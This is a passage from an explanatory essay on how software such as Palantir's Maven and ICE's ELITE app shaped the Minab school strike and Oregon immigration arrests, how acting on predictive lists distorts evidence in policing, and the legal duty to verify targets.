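Minab was a deliberate target, the military's term for one it selects in advance. Former officers told Albergotti that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up lists of such targets over decades, and that military lawyers examine them. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at the targets again. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to find what has changed between old and new satellite images.

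The image models could have helped here, but under this practice someone had to suspect a change before anyone used software to look for one. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

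The site passed through several stages of human review. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that an entry is out of date. If their checks are independent, all five will miss the error only about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If they all rely on the same database entry, that chance stays close to 50%, even though five approvals can look like strong corroboration.

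Until recently, a Pentagon team of specialists in civilian harm might also have reviewed the Minab site. Such teams mapped the civilians around a target and worked out less risky ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of these teams by about 90% overall, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No civilian harm specialist reviewed Minab. Their review was never mandatory, and officials don't know whether it would have raised doubts.

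### The pace of the first day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. The school was entered in the system under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

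In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets in the earlier Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in this war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If two weeks is 80 working hours, that is less than two and a half minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his product, and planning a strike is not the same as checking the intelligence for it. But if the software saves that much labour, some of the time saved could go into checking that intelligence. At half an hour per site, 50 analysts could compare 1,000 fixed sites with recent pictures in ten hours.

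Fifty trained analysts may not have been available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### Stale records or reliance on AI

Early reports mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources said in March 2026 that human analysts had failed to notice or record the changes, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this error because it can take in far more information. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was not the AI. He believed the missiles had flown to the coordinates they were given.

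By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry were describing a longer chain of failures that included the rushed schedule and too much reliance on AI. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake.

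The first explanation covers how the error got into the system and the second why nobody caught it, so both could be true. The outdated database entry was several years older than the war, and nobody had updated it even though reviewers had looked at the building several times, so a slower campaign might have hit the school too. But an AI-enabled system had the site on its list and recommended it, which counts against the claim that AI would have avoided the mistake.

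If the officials are right about what people expected, this was an error of omission. The staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked. They could have made that assumption even if Palantir is right about its contract.

After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software can find such errors, but only if someone builds it to look for them.

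In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after US forces misidentified the target, and no public evidence suggests that software had proposed it. In Kabul, as in Minab and perhaps Barisha, the weapon hit its intended target, but the attackers were wrong about who or what was there. Two or three cases are too few to show whether such mistakes are more common with software or without it. The Kabul strike led the Biden administration to build up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut.

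### The unpublished findings

The Pentagon's full investigation began in March 2026. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released the report. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that members of Congress were pressing for its release. CNN reported the same month that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump had said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

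In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. The mission concluded that the failure to verify the school as a military target "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

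In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether anyone used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human verified it. The officials' accounts partly answer the first question. The officials said the identification came from the old database entry and that Maven put the site among the recommended targets for the first day. They addressed the second question by describing the intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders who normally review a target, but they did not identify anyone who had compared this one with a current image.

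## Address scores and custody recommendations in US immigration enforcement

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) rely on records of where people live, which they look up in ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), an app from Palantir, which also makes the Maven Smart System. ELITE maps people whom ICE might deport and scores how likely each of them is to be at a given address. Address records go out of date whenever somebody moves. Outdated records also led the US military to strike the school in Minab, because its database was years out of date about what stood on the site.

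Most public knowledge of the app comes from its user guide and from officers' sworn testimony in Oregon. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a news report from January 2026, drew on both. Two weeks later the site published a retyped version of the guide as *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

### Pins, dossiers and shapes

An officer who opens ELITE sees a map with a pin for each potential target. Selecting a pin opens a dossier with the person's name, date of birth, photograph and Alien Registration Number, which immigration authorities assign to a foreign national. According to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*, the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and a source called CLEAR, which may be a commercial investigation service from Thomson Reuters.

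A score from 0 to 100 appears beside the address. According to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain*, the score estimates how likely the person is to be at that address now. Officers use it to decide whether to visit the address with an administrative warrant, which is signed by an immigration official rather than a judge.

ICE has not explained how ELITE calculates the score, but any method must handle conflicting records. Suppose a man gave one address on an immigration form in 2019 and another to a clinic last month. The newer record is probably more accurate. But if two other agencies copied the 2019 form, three databases now list the old address, and officers relying on a method that counts matching records would be sent to whoever lives there now.

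Officers can filter the pins by "Bios & IDs", "Criminality", "Location" and "Operations". They can select people one at a time, or draw a shape on the map and select everyone inside it who matches the filters. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the guide, ELITE also has a heat map and can export lists of targets. During "special operations" against "groups of pre-defined aliens", users may need to turn off the app's normal safeguards.

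In January 2026, officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, improperly shared data about millions of people with immigration officials. ICE passed the data to Palantir, according to court filings described in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir says the dataset has since been deleted. People usually give a health programme an address where they receive mail, so these records would be unusually useful for finding them.

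By May 2026, ICE officers could look up information on 20 million people through Palantir's systems. Matthew Elliston, a senior ICE official, said at a trade fair in Phoenix that investigative work that once took hours now took 10 to 15 minutes, according to Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026), relaying a report by 404 Media.

### Why officers go where the pins are dense

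The address with the highest score is the best choice for a team looking for one particular person, but not for a team trying to make as many arrests as possible, as a hypothetical map with three places shows. "Listed" people are those with a pin on the map.

| Place | Pins | Score of each pin | Listed people expected to live there | Other residents | Share of residents who are listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
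| Farmhouse | 1 | 90 | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| Street of houses | 5 | 40 | 2 | 35 | 5% |
| Apartment complex | 30 | 20 | 6 | 270 | 2% |

The fourth column is the number of pins multiplied by the score, divided by 100, which assumes that a score of 20 means a 20% chance. On that assumption, the apartment complex is the best place for arrests, even though ELITE is probably wrong about each pin there. If the addresses are independent, the chance that none of the 30 people lives there is about 0.1% (0.8 to the thirtieth power), compared with 10% at the farmhouse.

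An officer identified in court as JB described similar reasoning. He testified that officers would head for "a more dense population" and would not bother with a house that had one pin and a 10% likelihood of the person living there.

The order is reversed in the last column. About half of the people who come out of the farmhouse are listed, compared with one in 46 at the apartment complex. The place with the most potential arrests is therefore also the place where anyone officers stop is least likely to be someone they came for. With a minimum score of 80, the team would go to the farmhouse, so whether officers use ELITE to find individuals or to choose neighbourhoods depends a good deal on ICE's instructions.

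A woman who lives in the complex and has no pin has no score either, and her neighbours' scores contain no information about her immigration status. Even if better data raised all 30 scores to 100, officers would know only that 30 of the 300 residents were listed. In January 2026, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, defended officers who asked people near a target to prove who they were, calling this part of "targeted enforcement". Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, replied that being near an operation hardly indicates that someone is in the country illegally, and that officers need some other basis for a stop.

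A pin on the map is also weak evidence of immigration status. Officers in Oregon testified that the map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean only that they had once had contact with immigration authorities. The term could cover lawful immigrants who had later become citizens. If half of the listed people in the complex were citizens or lawful residents (again an invented figure), the team could expect to find three people it might deport among the 276 residents.

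### The raid in Woodburn

Woodburn is a town in Oregon with many farmworkers, and about 63% of its residents are Hispanic. ICE agents went there on the morning of 30 October 2025 as part of a campaign the government called Operation Black Rose. Much is known about that morning because Mustafa Kasubhai, the judge in the resulting case, ordered the agents involved to testify in person under oath. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the testimony and the judge's opinion in detail.

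Officers said they used ELITE, which one of them compared to Google Maps, to find areas with many potential targets. For this operation, the Portland field office passed on "intelligence" about an apartment complex. Agents there read out number plates at random, and a colleague ran them through a database. In a group chat, one officer called the site "target rich", meaning several of the vehicles belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus.

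The agents then saw a man get into a white van. The van's registered owner was on a target list, so they followed it, assuming without confirmation that the driver was the owner. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the police app told officers to investigate when a driver was not a car's owner. The team later said that it had suspected smuggling or trafficking, but Kasubhai found this unfounded and a pretext. In his view, ICE had been "casting dragnets" over towns like Woodburn because many agricultural workers lived there.

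One of the people the agents arrested was a woman the court calls M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her with Mobile Fortify, an ICE phone app that compares a face with stored photographs. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else, so at least one of the results was wrong. The judge noted that only fingerprints could have made the officers certain. The officers took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day.

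Her lawyers also went to court that day, and ICE released her within a few days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. A man ICE had arrested on his way home from work on 14 October later joined the case.

Other detentions from that autumn ended similarly. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025) also covers a woman identified as MLGG. Agents stopped her van in October as she and several others were traveling to a holly farm. She denied the government's claim that she had admitted to having no immigration status. She did have a deportation order from 2017, when she was 14, but the 90-day period for carrying it out had long expired, and Judge Aiken ruled that ICE could not detain her. Even an accurate record of the order would therefore not have justified holding her.

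### Eight arrests a day

One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Camilla Wamsley, who ran ICE operations in Oregon, Washington and Alaska, told a court she had set a goal of 30 a day for the region, twice the 2024 goal, as Maldanado reported for the Oregon Capital Chronicle. Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, put the national target at 3,000 a day.

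The teams in Oregon can't have met such a goal consistently. ICE's acting head, Todd Lyons, announced that over 100 federal officers had made more than 1,100 arrests between 27 September and 1 March, according to OPB's *Portland immigration operation spanned months, included 100 ICE agents* (2026). That is about seven a day for the whole state, fewer than the goal for one team.

Still, an arrest goal can influence where a team goes even if the team misses it. On the invented map, the complex has the most listed people, with six. Officers who need eight arrests would therefore have to visit more than one place or arrest people who are not on the map. If the goal were to arrest one named person, the farmhouse would be the obvious choice.

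### What the court held

Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction on 4 February 2026 and explained it in a longer opinion on 27 February. Federal immigration law allows an officer to arrest someone without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. The judge found a pattern of arrests in Oregon in which agents had not considered whether the person was likely to escape.

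His order, quoted in Reason, forbids warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon without a prior "individualized determination" that the person is likely to escape. It protects everyone ICE has arrested this way in the state since 28 September 2025, or will in future, and requires the government to report on its warrantless arrests every thirty days.

The order doesn't prohibit ELITE or Mobile Fortify. It concerns the risk that a person will escape, which neither tool assesses, since ELITE estimates where people live and Mobile Fortify suggests who they are. Officers are supposed to judge that risk from factors such as a person's family, job and ties to the community. A high address score might even indicate a lower risk, because someone whose records all point to one home should be fairly easy to find again once an officer has a warrant.

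Kasubhai also warned that inaccurate data could lead agents to people who were lawfully in the country. One officer who used the ELITE app had testified that its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". This is one officer's impression, and it is unclear whether he meant wrong addresses, wrong people or people who had moved. ICE has published no error rate to compare it with.

The government's lawyers said Lyons had solved the problem in January, when he told agents in a memo to assess and document the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. The judge doubted that agents' conduct had matched the memo. His ruling is preliminary, which means he found the plaintiffs likely to win. The government appealed in April 2026.

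### A targeting tool or an address book

In its public list of AI systems, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes ELITE much more modestly than the officers did. DHS says the app produces "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard form, and is not supposed to be a "principal basis" for decisions with legal effect. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) explain in *From Records to Raids* that this wording matters because federal policy requires agencies to manage the risks of "high impact" AI, and DHS has classified ELITE as not high impact.

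The user guide describes ELITE as "a targeting tool" for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". ELITE can filter people by criminality and select everyone in a neighbourhood, which a tool that only stored addresses would not need to do. The ACLU concludes that the department's list appears to significantly understate what the product can do, and the guide and the testimony support that conclusion.

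DHS could still be right that ELITE is not the principal basis for any single arrest. In Woodburn, agents received a tip from their field office, followed a van because of its number plate and scanned a woman's face after they had stopped her. If ELITE led them to that part of Oregon, it was one step among several. But software that chooses the neighbourhood has a large effect on who gets arrested, because officers can only stop the people who are there. A department that checks whether each arrest rested mainly on the software may never find one that did, and so may overlook this effect.

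People shown on the map also have little chance to correct the data about them. If ELITE counts as a "matching program" under federal privacy law, agencies must notify people and let them verify their data before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no clear sign that the agencies had done this and no public agreement between the agencies, but they consider the public record too limited to establish whether the law applies.

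### Who can open the app

*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), published in The Intercept in September, reported that newly hired officers were using ELITE before ICE had finished checking their backgrounds. ICE had recently added more than 12,000 employees. Five ICE officials from different regions said the app comes on every deportation officer's phone, and that officers with incomplete checks were still working in all five regions, some nearly a year after being hired. One officer from the hiring surge said ELITE was among the first applications new officers received.

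The same report found that the government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE. An unpublished one might exist, but Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse. She also warned that unvetted staff could misuse the data. An officer could, for example, look up a former partner's address, and a more accurate address score would make that easier.

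Neither DHS nor Palantir answered Loftus's questions. DHS had earlier told the Associated Press that new officers started under a temporary status while vetting continued, according to Particle News' *AP investigation flags vetting gaps in ICE's 12,000 hire surge*. In that reply, DHS defended the hiring but didn't explain why officers needed the dossiers before the checks were complete.

Some recruits also had less training than ICE intended. The New Republic reports that an AI tool for sorting applications wrongly classed many people as experienced law-enforcement officers, so they took a four-week online course instead of an eight-week course. These recruits have to decide on the street whether a pin, a number plate or a "similar person" is enough to act on.

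### When the software recommends release

One of the Woodburn officers said that ELITE's leads were generally inaccurate, and another was unsure of the face match, but the arrests went ahead anyway. This differs from typical automation bias, in which people trust a system's output too much. The officers apparently used the tools to find people they already had orders to find, and their doubts about the output made little difference. They may have played down their trust in the software because they were testifying in a lawsuit about their arrests, but they had just as much reason to claim that it had given them solid grounds.

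Officers' use of ELITE can't show whether they defer to software in general. Every pin marks a possible arrest, so the tool's suggestions nearly always agree with the policy. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment was originally a better test because it recommended either detention or release for people officers had already arrested, and a recommendation to release could conflict with what an officer's superiors wanted. In 2017 ICE changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release, Reuters reported in 2018.

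Suppose that software of the original kind assesses 1,000 people and recommends release for 400 and detention for 600. The table compares three invented offices:

| Office | Released, of the 400 recommended for release | Detained, of the 600 recommended for detention | Decisions that agree with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the software | 380 | 570 | 95% |
| Distrusts the software | 240 | 360 | 60% |
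| Has orders to detain almost everyone | 20 | 590 | 61% |

The second and third offices overrule the software about equally often, so the overall override rate can't distinguish them. The second office overrules both kinds of recommendation at the same rate, as one would expect from algorithm aversion. The third follows nearly every recommendation to detain and overrules nearly every recommendation to release. Anyone who examined only the people in detention would think its officers very obedient to the software, because it had recommended detention for 590 of the 970 and an officer could cite the score in each of those 590 files.

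Removing the option to recommend release, as ICE did in 2017, can raise the agreement rate without changing who is detained. In the invented example, all 1,000 recommendations would then be for detention, and agreement in the third office would rise from 61% to 97% with the same 970 people detained.

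## How acting on a list distorts the evidence about it

An agreement rate like the one in ICE's custody decisions shows how often officers followed the software, but not whether they were right to. Measuring the software's accuracy requires finding out the truth about both the people it suggested and those it didn't. But agencies mostly learn about the people they act on, and they use those records to judge the system and sometimes to retrain it.

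### Outcomes that nobody observes

In Sami's town, the lieutenant approved 37 of the 67 people the model suggested, and 18 of the 37 were members of the armed group. Suppose soldiers detain all 37 and somehow establish whether each is a member. The army then knows that it detained 19 people by mistake, but it has learned nothing about the 933 people below the threshold, two of whom are members. Every member it knows about scored above the threshold, so the model appears from the army's records to catch 100% of members, when it catches 90%.

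A label is the recorded outcome on which engineers train or test a model. Labels are selective when earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem using judges' bail decisions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medicine has long had a version of it, called verification bias. Doctors can misjudge how well a cheaper test works if they give the definitive test only to patients who already seem ill.

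D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem at a company that wanted software to approve small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the software would have refused, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid. He couldn't do this for applications that the officer had refused and the software would have approved, because no loan had been made.

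The army would have the same trouble evaluating a new model. Suppose it suggests 50 people, of whom soldiers have already detained 30 and found 15 to be members. Nobody has investigated the other 20. The new model's precision could be anywhere from 30% (15 of 50) to 70% (35 of 50), depending on how many of those 20 are members.

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such methods often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. If officers never investigate a certain kind of person, there are no outcomes from that group to weight. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree, which seems reasonable when doctors all consider a patient healthy.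 It would be dangerous in Xinjiang, where officers agreed about flagged people because they had orders to detain them.

Preventive detention conceals which detentions were unnecessary. A defendant in jail can't miss his court date, so earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk software is supposed to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. A judge's mistake is visible if she releases a man who then attacks someone, but nobody finds out if she jails a man who would have caused no trouble.

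### Two districts with equal crime

Records also influence where officials look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of software that decides where to send police patrols. Its main example is PredPol, a commercial product based on a model of earthquake aftershocks. That approach works for earthquakes because there are seismographs everywhere, as a critic quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) observes, but police find incidents only where they go.

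In the simplest version, one officer randomly picks one of two districts to visit each day, and each district's chance of being picked equals its share of past records. If she comes across a crime, she adds a record for the district she is visiting, but crimes in the other district go unrecorded that day.

Suppose police send out 100 patrols a round, a number that makes the averages easier to follow. Crime is equal in districts A and B, so a patrol has a one-in-ten chance of finding an incident in either. A starts with 60 records and B with 40 because police used to patrol A more. The last two columns show a cruder policy that sends every patrol to the district with more records.

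| Round | Records in A and B, patrols split by share | A's share | Records in A and B, all patrols to the higher district | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 66 and 44 | 60% | 70 and 40 | 64% |
| 2 | 72 and 48 | 60% | 80 and 40 | 67% |
| 3 | 78 and 52 | 60% | 90 and 40 | 69% |
| 10 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |

When police split the patrols, A's share stays constant. After ten rounds they have found 60 new incidents in A and 40 in B, which looks like strong evidence that A has 50% more crime than B. Under the cruder policy, A's share keeps rising towards 100%.

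Real patrols' results vary by chance from day to day, so the split will drift. Ensign and colleagues show that when crime is equal, A's share eventually settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend only on the starting records. If each district starts with one record, any final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If they start with 600 and 400, A's share will almost certainly end up within five percentage points of 60%, so a long biased history is harder to escape than a short one.

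The runaway result occurs only if crime rates differ, though the difference can be tiny. If patrols find incidents 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends all patrols to the second district, even though its share in proportion to those rates would be about 52%. This can take a very long time. If the districts start with equal numbers of records and police keep every record, the first district's records have to grow about a thousandfold before the second has twice as many. The shift should happen faster with software that discards old records, as PredPol does.

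Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Reports from residents reduce the distortion because they don't depend on where patrols go. When these reports get half the weight, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct share.

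That result assumes that people are equally likely to report crime everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. In that simulation, software trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims often did not report crimes.

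### Discounting what patrols find

The software can correct for this by discarding incidents in proportion to how often police go to each district. If they go to one district 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those in the other district. In the first round of the table, patrols find six incidents in A and four in B. Dropping 60% of the six and 40% of the four leaves an average of 2.4 in each. Both districts now gain records at the same rate, and A's share slowly falls towards half.

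In the simulations this brought the patrols close to the correct split, and it worked on PredPol without any change to the software, since it only filters the data going in. But it requires a record of both where patrols went and what they found, and it cannot correct the data for a district that police never visit. The proof also assumes that discovered and reported incidents track real crime, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy might fail otherwise.

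It is less clear how much damage the loop does in practice. A randomised field trial published in 2018 found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial didn't track the long-term effects of retraining. Their 300-day simulation of Baltimore found similar feedback in ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics. The predictive software was fairer on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so this kind of loop doesn't always send more patrols to the group one would expect.

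### The list in Chicago

A list of people can also generate more data for itself, because police record more about anyone they watch. In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders a Strategic Subject List of 426 people it considered at especially high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first model used only arrest networks. For each person, it counted the homicide victims who had earlier been arrested with that person or with one of that person's co-arrestees. Police staff then adjusted the list using their own intelligence.

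*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Because the police would not assign people to the list at random, the researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 people who had similar links to homicide victims but were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests and risk score.

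Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced. However, when the researchers repeated the calculation with false starting dates in the preceding six months, they found even larger falls, so the decline had begun before the list. Any effect on the city's total would have been hard to detect, because only three of the 405 people killed in the following year were on the list. Saving all three would have cut homicides by less than 1%. Listed people were also no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed.

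People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched group, and its margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 6.7 times. The study tested five outcomes, so the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck is up to about 7%.

If the difference is real, the list may have been good at predicting who would shoot somebody. Even after weighting, the comparison group had a lower average risk score than the listed people, 209 against 269. The researchers adjusted for that gap but could not adjust for unrecorded intelligence that had led police to choose particular names. But people who shoot others often get shot themselves, and the listed people were no more likely to be shot than the comparison group.

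Another possible explanation is that police looked harder at people on the list. Chicago police told the researchers that after a shooting they checked the list for possible suspects. Fortune (2016) reported that Hollywood, one of the study's authors, said the programme "just got lost" among other initiatives until police needed to locate suspects. Listed people had more recorded contact with police, but this contact didn't explain the arrests. That is consistent with officers going straight to the list when they had a case to solve.

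Police attention seems the better explanation, though nine arrests are too few to be sure. Suppose that listed people and a matching group each commit 30 shootings. If police solve 30% of the listed group's shootings because they start with the list, and 10% of the other group's, they make nine arrests among listed people and three in the matching group. The list then looks three times as good at finding shooters as it is. Saunders and colleagues thought the list might have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. That would be true if police arrested the right people, but the researchers counted arrests, not convictions.

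Being listed might also have made violence more likely. The researchers found no convincing evidence of this but couldn't rule it out, partly because the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine people. Robert McDaniel, whose record consisted of marijuana possession and illegal gambling, learned that he was on the list when police came to his home. He was later shot twice. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which draws on Matt Stroud's reporting for The Verge, blames the programme. If that is right, a simple check of the list's accuracy would still count McDaniel as a successful prediction.

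In a later claim about accuracy, the developers said that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved list became involved in gun violence within 18 months. Police learn who fired a gun largely by arresting people, so the 29% may include people whose arrests the list helped bring about.

### What became of it

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The software scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a non-violent misdemeanour. A gunshot victim with no arrests had no score, although the model was supposed to predict victims as well as offenders.

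The model counted arrests even when they did not lead to a conviction. From 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors could read them. Police warned some high-scoring people in person, and those they warned could face harsher charges if arrested again. A mistaken arrest could therefore raise a person's score and lead to harsher charges at the next arrest.

Users misread the scores as well. One district intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was a gang member, although police had identified only 16.3% of them as gang members. The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and neither it nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

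### Why wrongful flags seldom come to light

McDaniel knew about his score because the programme was meant to warn him, but most people never learn of theirs. In 2024, the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 states had used face recognition. Officers routinely failed to tell defendants about the search, according to *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, beSpacific's excerpt of the newspaper's report. A defendant who doesn't know that software picked him has no reason to ask for the other names on the candidate list.

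The suspect's lawyer may not learn from the police file that facial recognition was used. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, were told not to reveal the search, according to the Washington Post investigation quoted in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. The Post later found eight wrongful arrests and considered them "probably a small sample of the problem", according to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025). The ACLU's count of 15 probably also misses cases, because police often don't disclose the search.

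Secrecy can also keep people from disputing a flag they do know about. Upturn noted that Chicago never fully published its criteria for the list, and the Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version only after a long legal battle. A Palestinian in administrative detention may not see the evidence used to detain him.

If the army labels a man a militant and kills him at home, he can't contest the label, and it stays in the database unless relatives, journalists or the army reopen the case. Relatives rarely know that he had a score. Even a survivor who knows roughly what happened can have his claim rejected, as Barakat's was by the US military after the Barisha strike. If engineers then train the next model on the uncorrected label, people who resemble the dead man will score higher.

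### Records that would allow an outside count

An agency could make its errors countable without publishing anyone's name. An independent examiner would need access to:

- every search and suggestion, including those that led to nothing, with the date, the score, the threshold and the software version;
- what the reviewer saw, how long she took, and what she decided;
- where officers patrolled or searched, including the times they found nothing;
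- what finally happened to the person, with the evidence for it, and whether that evidence came from somewhere other than the suggestion.

With the first and last of these, the examiner could draw a random sample of suggestions and estimate how many were wrong. In Sami's town, 49 of the 67 suggestions were false positives, so even a sample of 20 would show a serious problem. Only two of the 933 people below the threshold were members, and a random sample of 200 of them would contain neither about 60% of the time. False positives, the errors that harm innocent people, are therefore much easier to count here than missed members, provided that somebody keeps the records.

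A randomised trial can also test whether the software improves officials' decisions. An agency would show reviewers the suggestion in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure how much better or worse humans decide with the software than without it, even though many outcomes remain unknown. It can only give a range for how well the software would do alone. The calculation assumes that a person's outcome depends on the decision and not on how officials reached it. Chicago's detectives may have violated that assumption each time they searched the list for suspects.

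Chicago eventually published part of its data. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* is still online, without names, and contains the arrest data from 2012 to 2016 that the algorithm used. Outsiders can use it to study how arrests and age relate to the scores, but they would also need court outcomes to find out which arrests were mistaken.

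## Legal duties and review procedures

Court outcomes could show which of Chicago's arrests were mistaken only after police had made them, but the law also puts duties on officials before they act. Soldiers must verify a target before attacking it, and police need evidence against a particular person before arresting them. These duties are the same whether a name came from an informant or a computer. Most of the dispute is about what officials must do with a score to meet these duties.

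### Verifying a target

The central rule for attacks is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a fighter or other military objective, not a civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

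Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, works out what this means for a system like Lavender. He uses +972's account as an illustration and takes no position on whether it is accurate. In his view, the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian:

1. Commanders and lawyers decide which class of people they may lawfully attack, such as the members of an armed group.
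2. They choose a method for sorting people into that class, with or without software.
3. They choose the features that will mark somebody as a member.
4. The software and a reviewer apply those features to a particular person.
5. The army identifies that person and finds out where he is.

A failure at any stage can undo careful work at the others. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building. Legal analysis of the intended target, however thorough, could not have prevented that mistake.

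The lieutenant in Sami's town works only on the fourth stage. Somebody else decided that frequent SIM swaps were suspicious, and an engineer or a commander set the threshold at 0.80. On Wolf's reading, the duty to verify covers those choices too, so an army can't meet it just by putting a conscientious officer at the end of the process.

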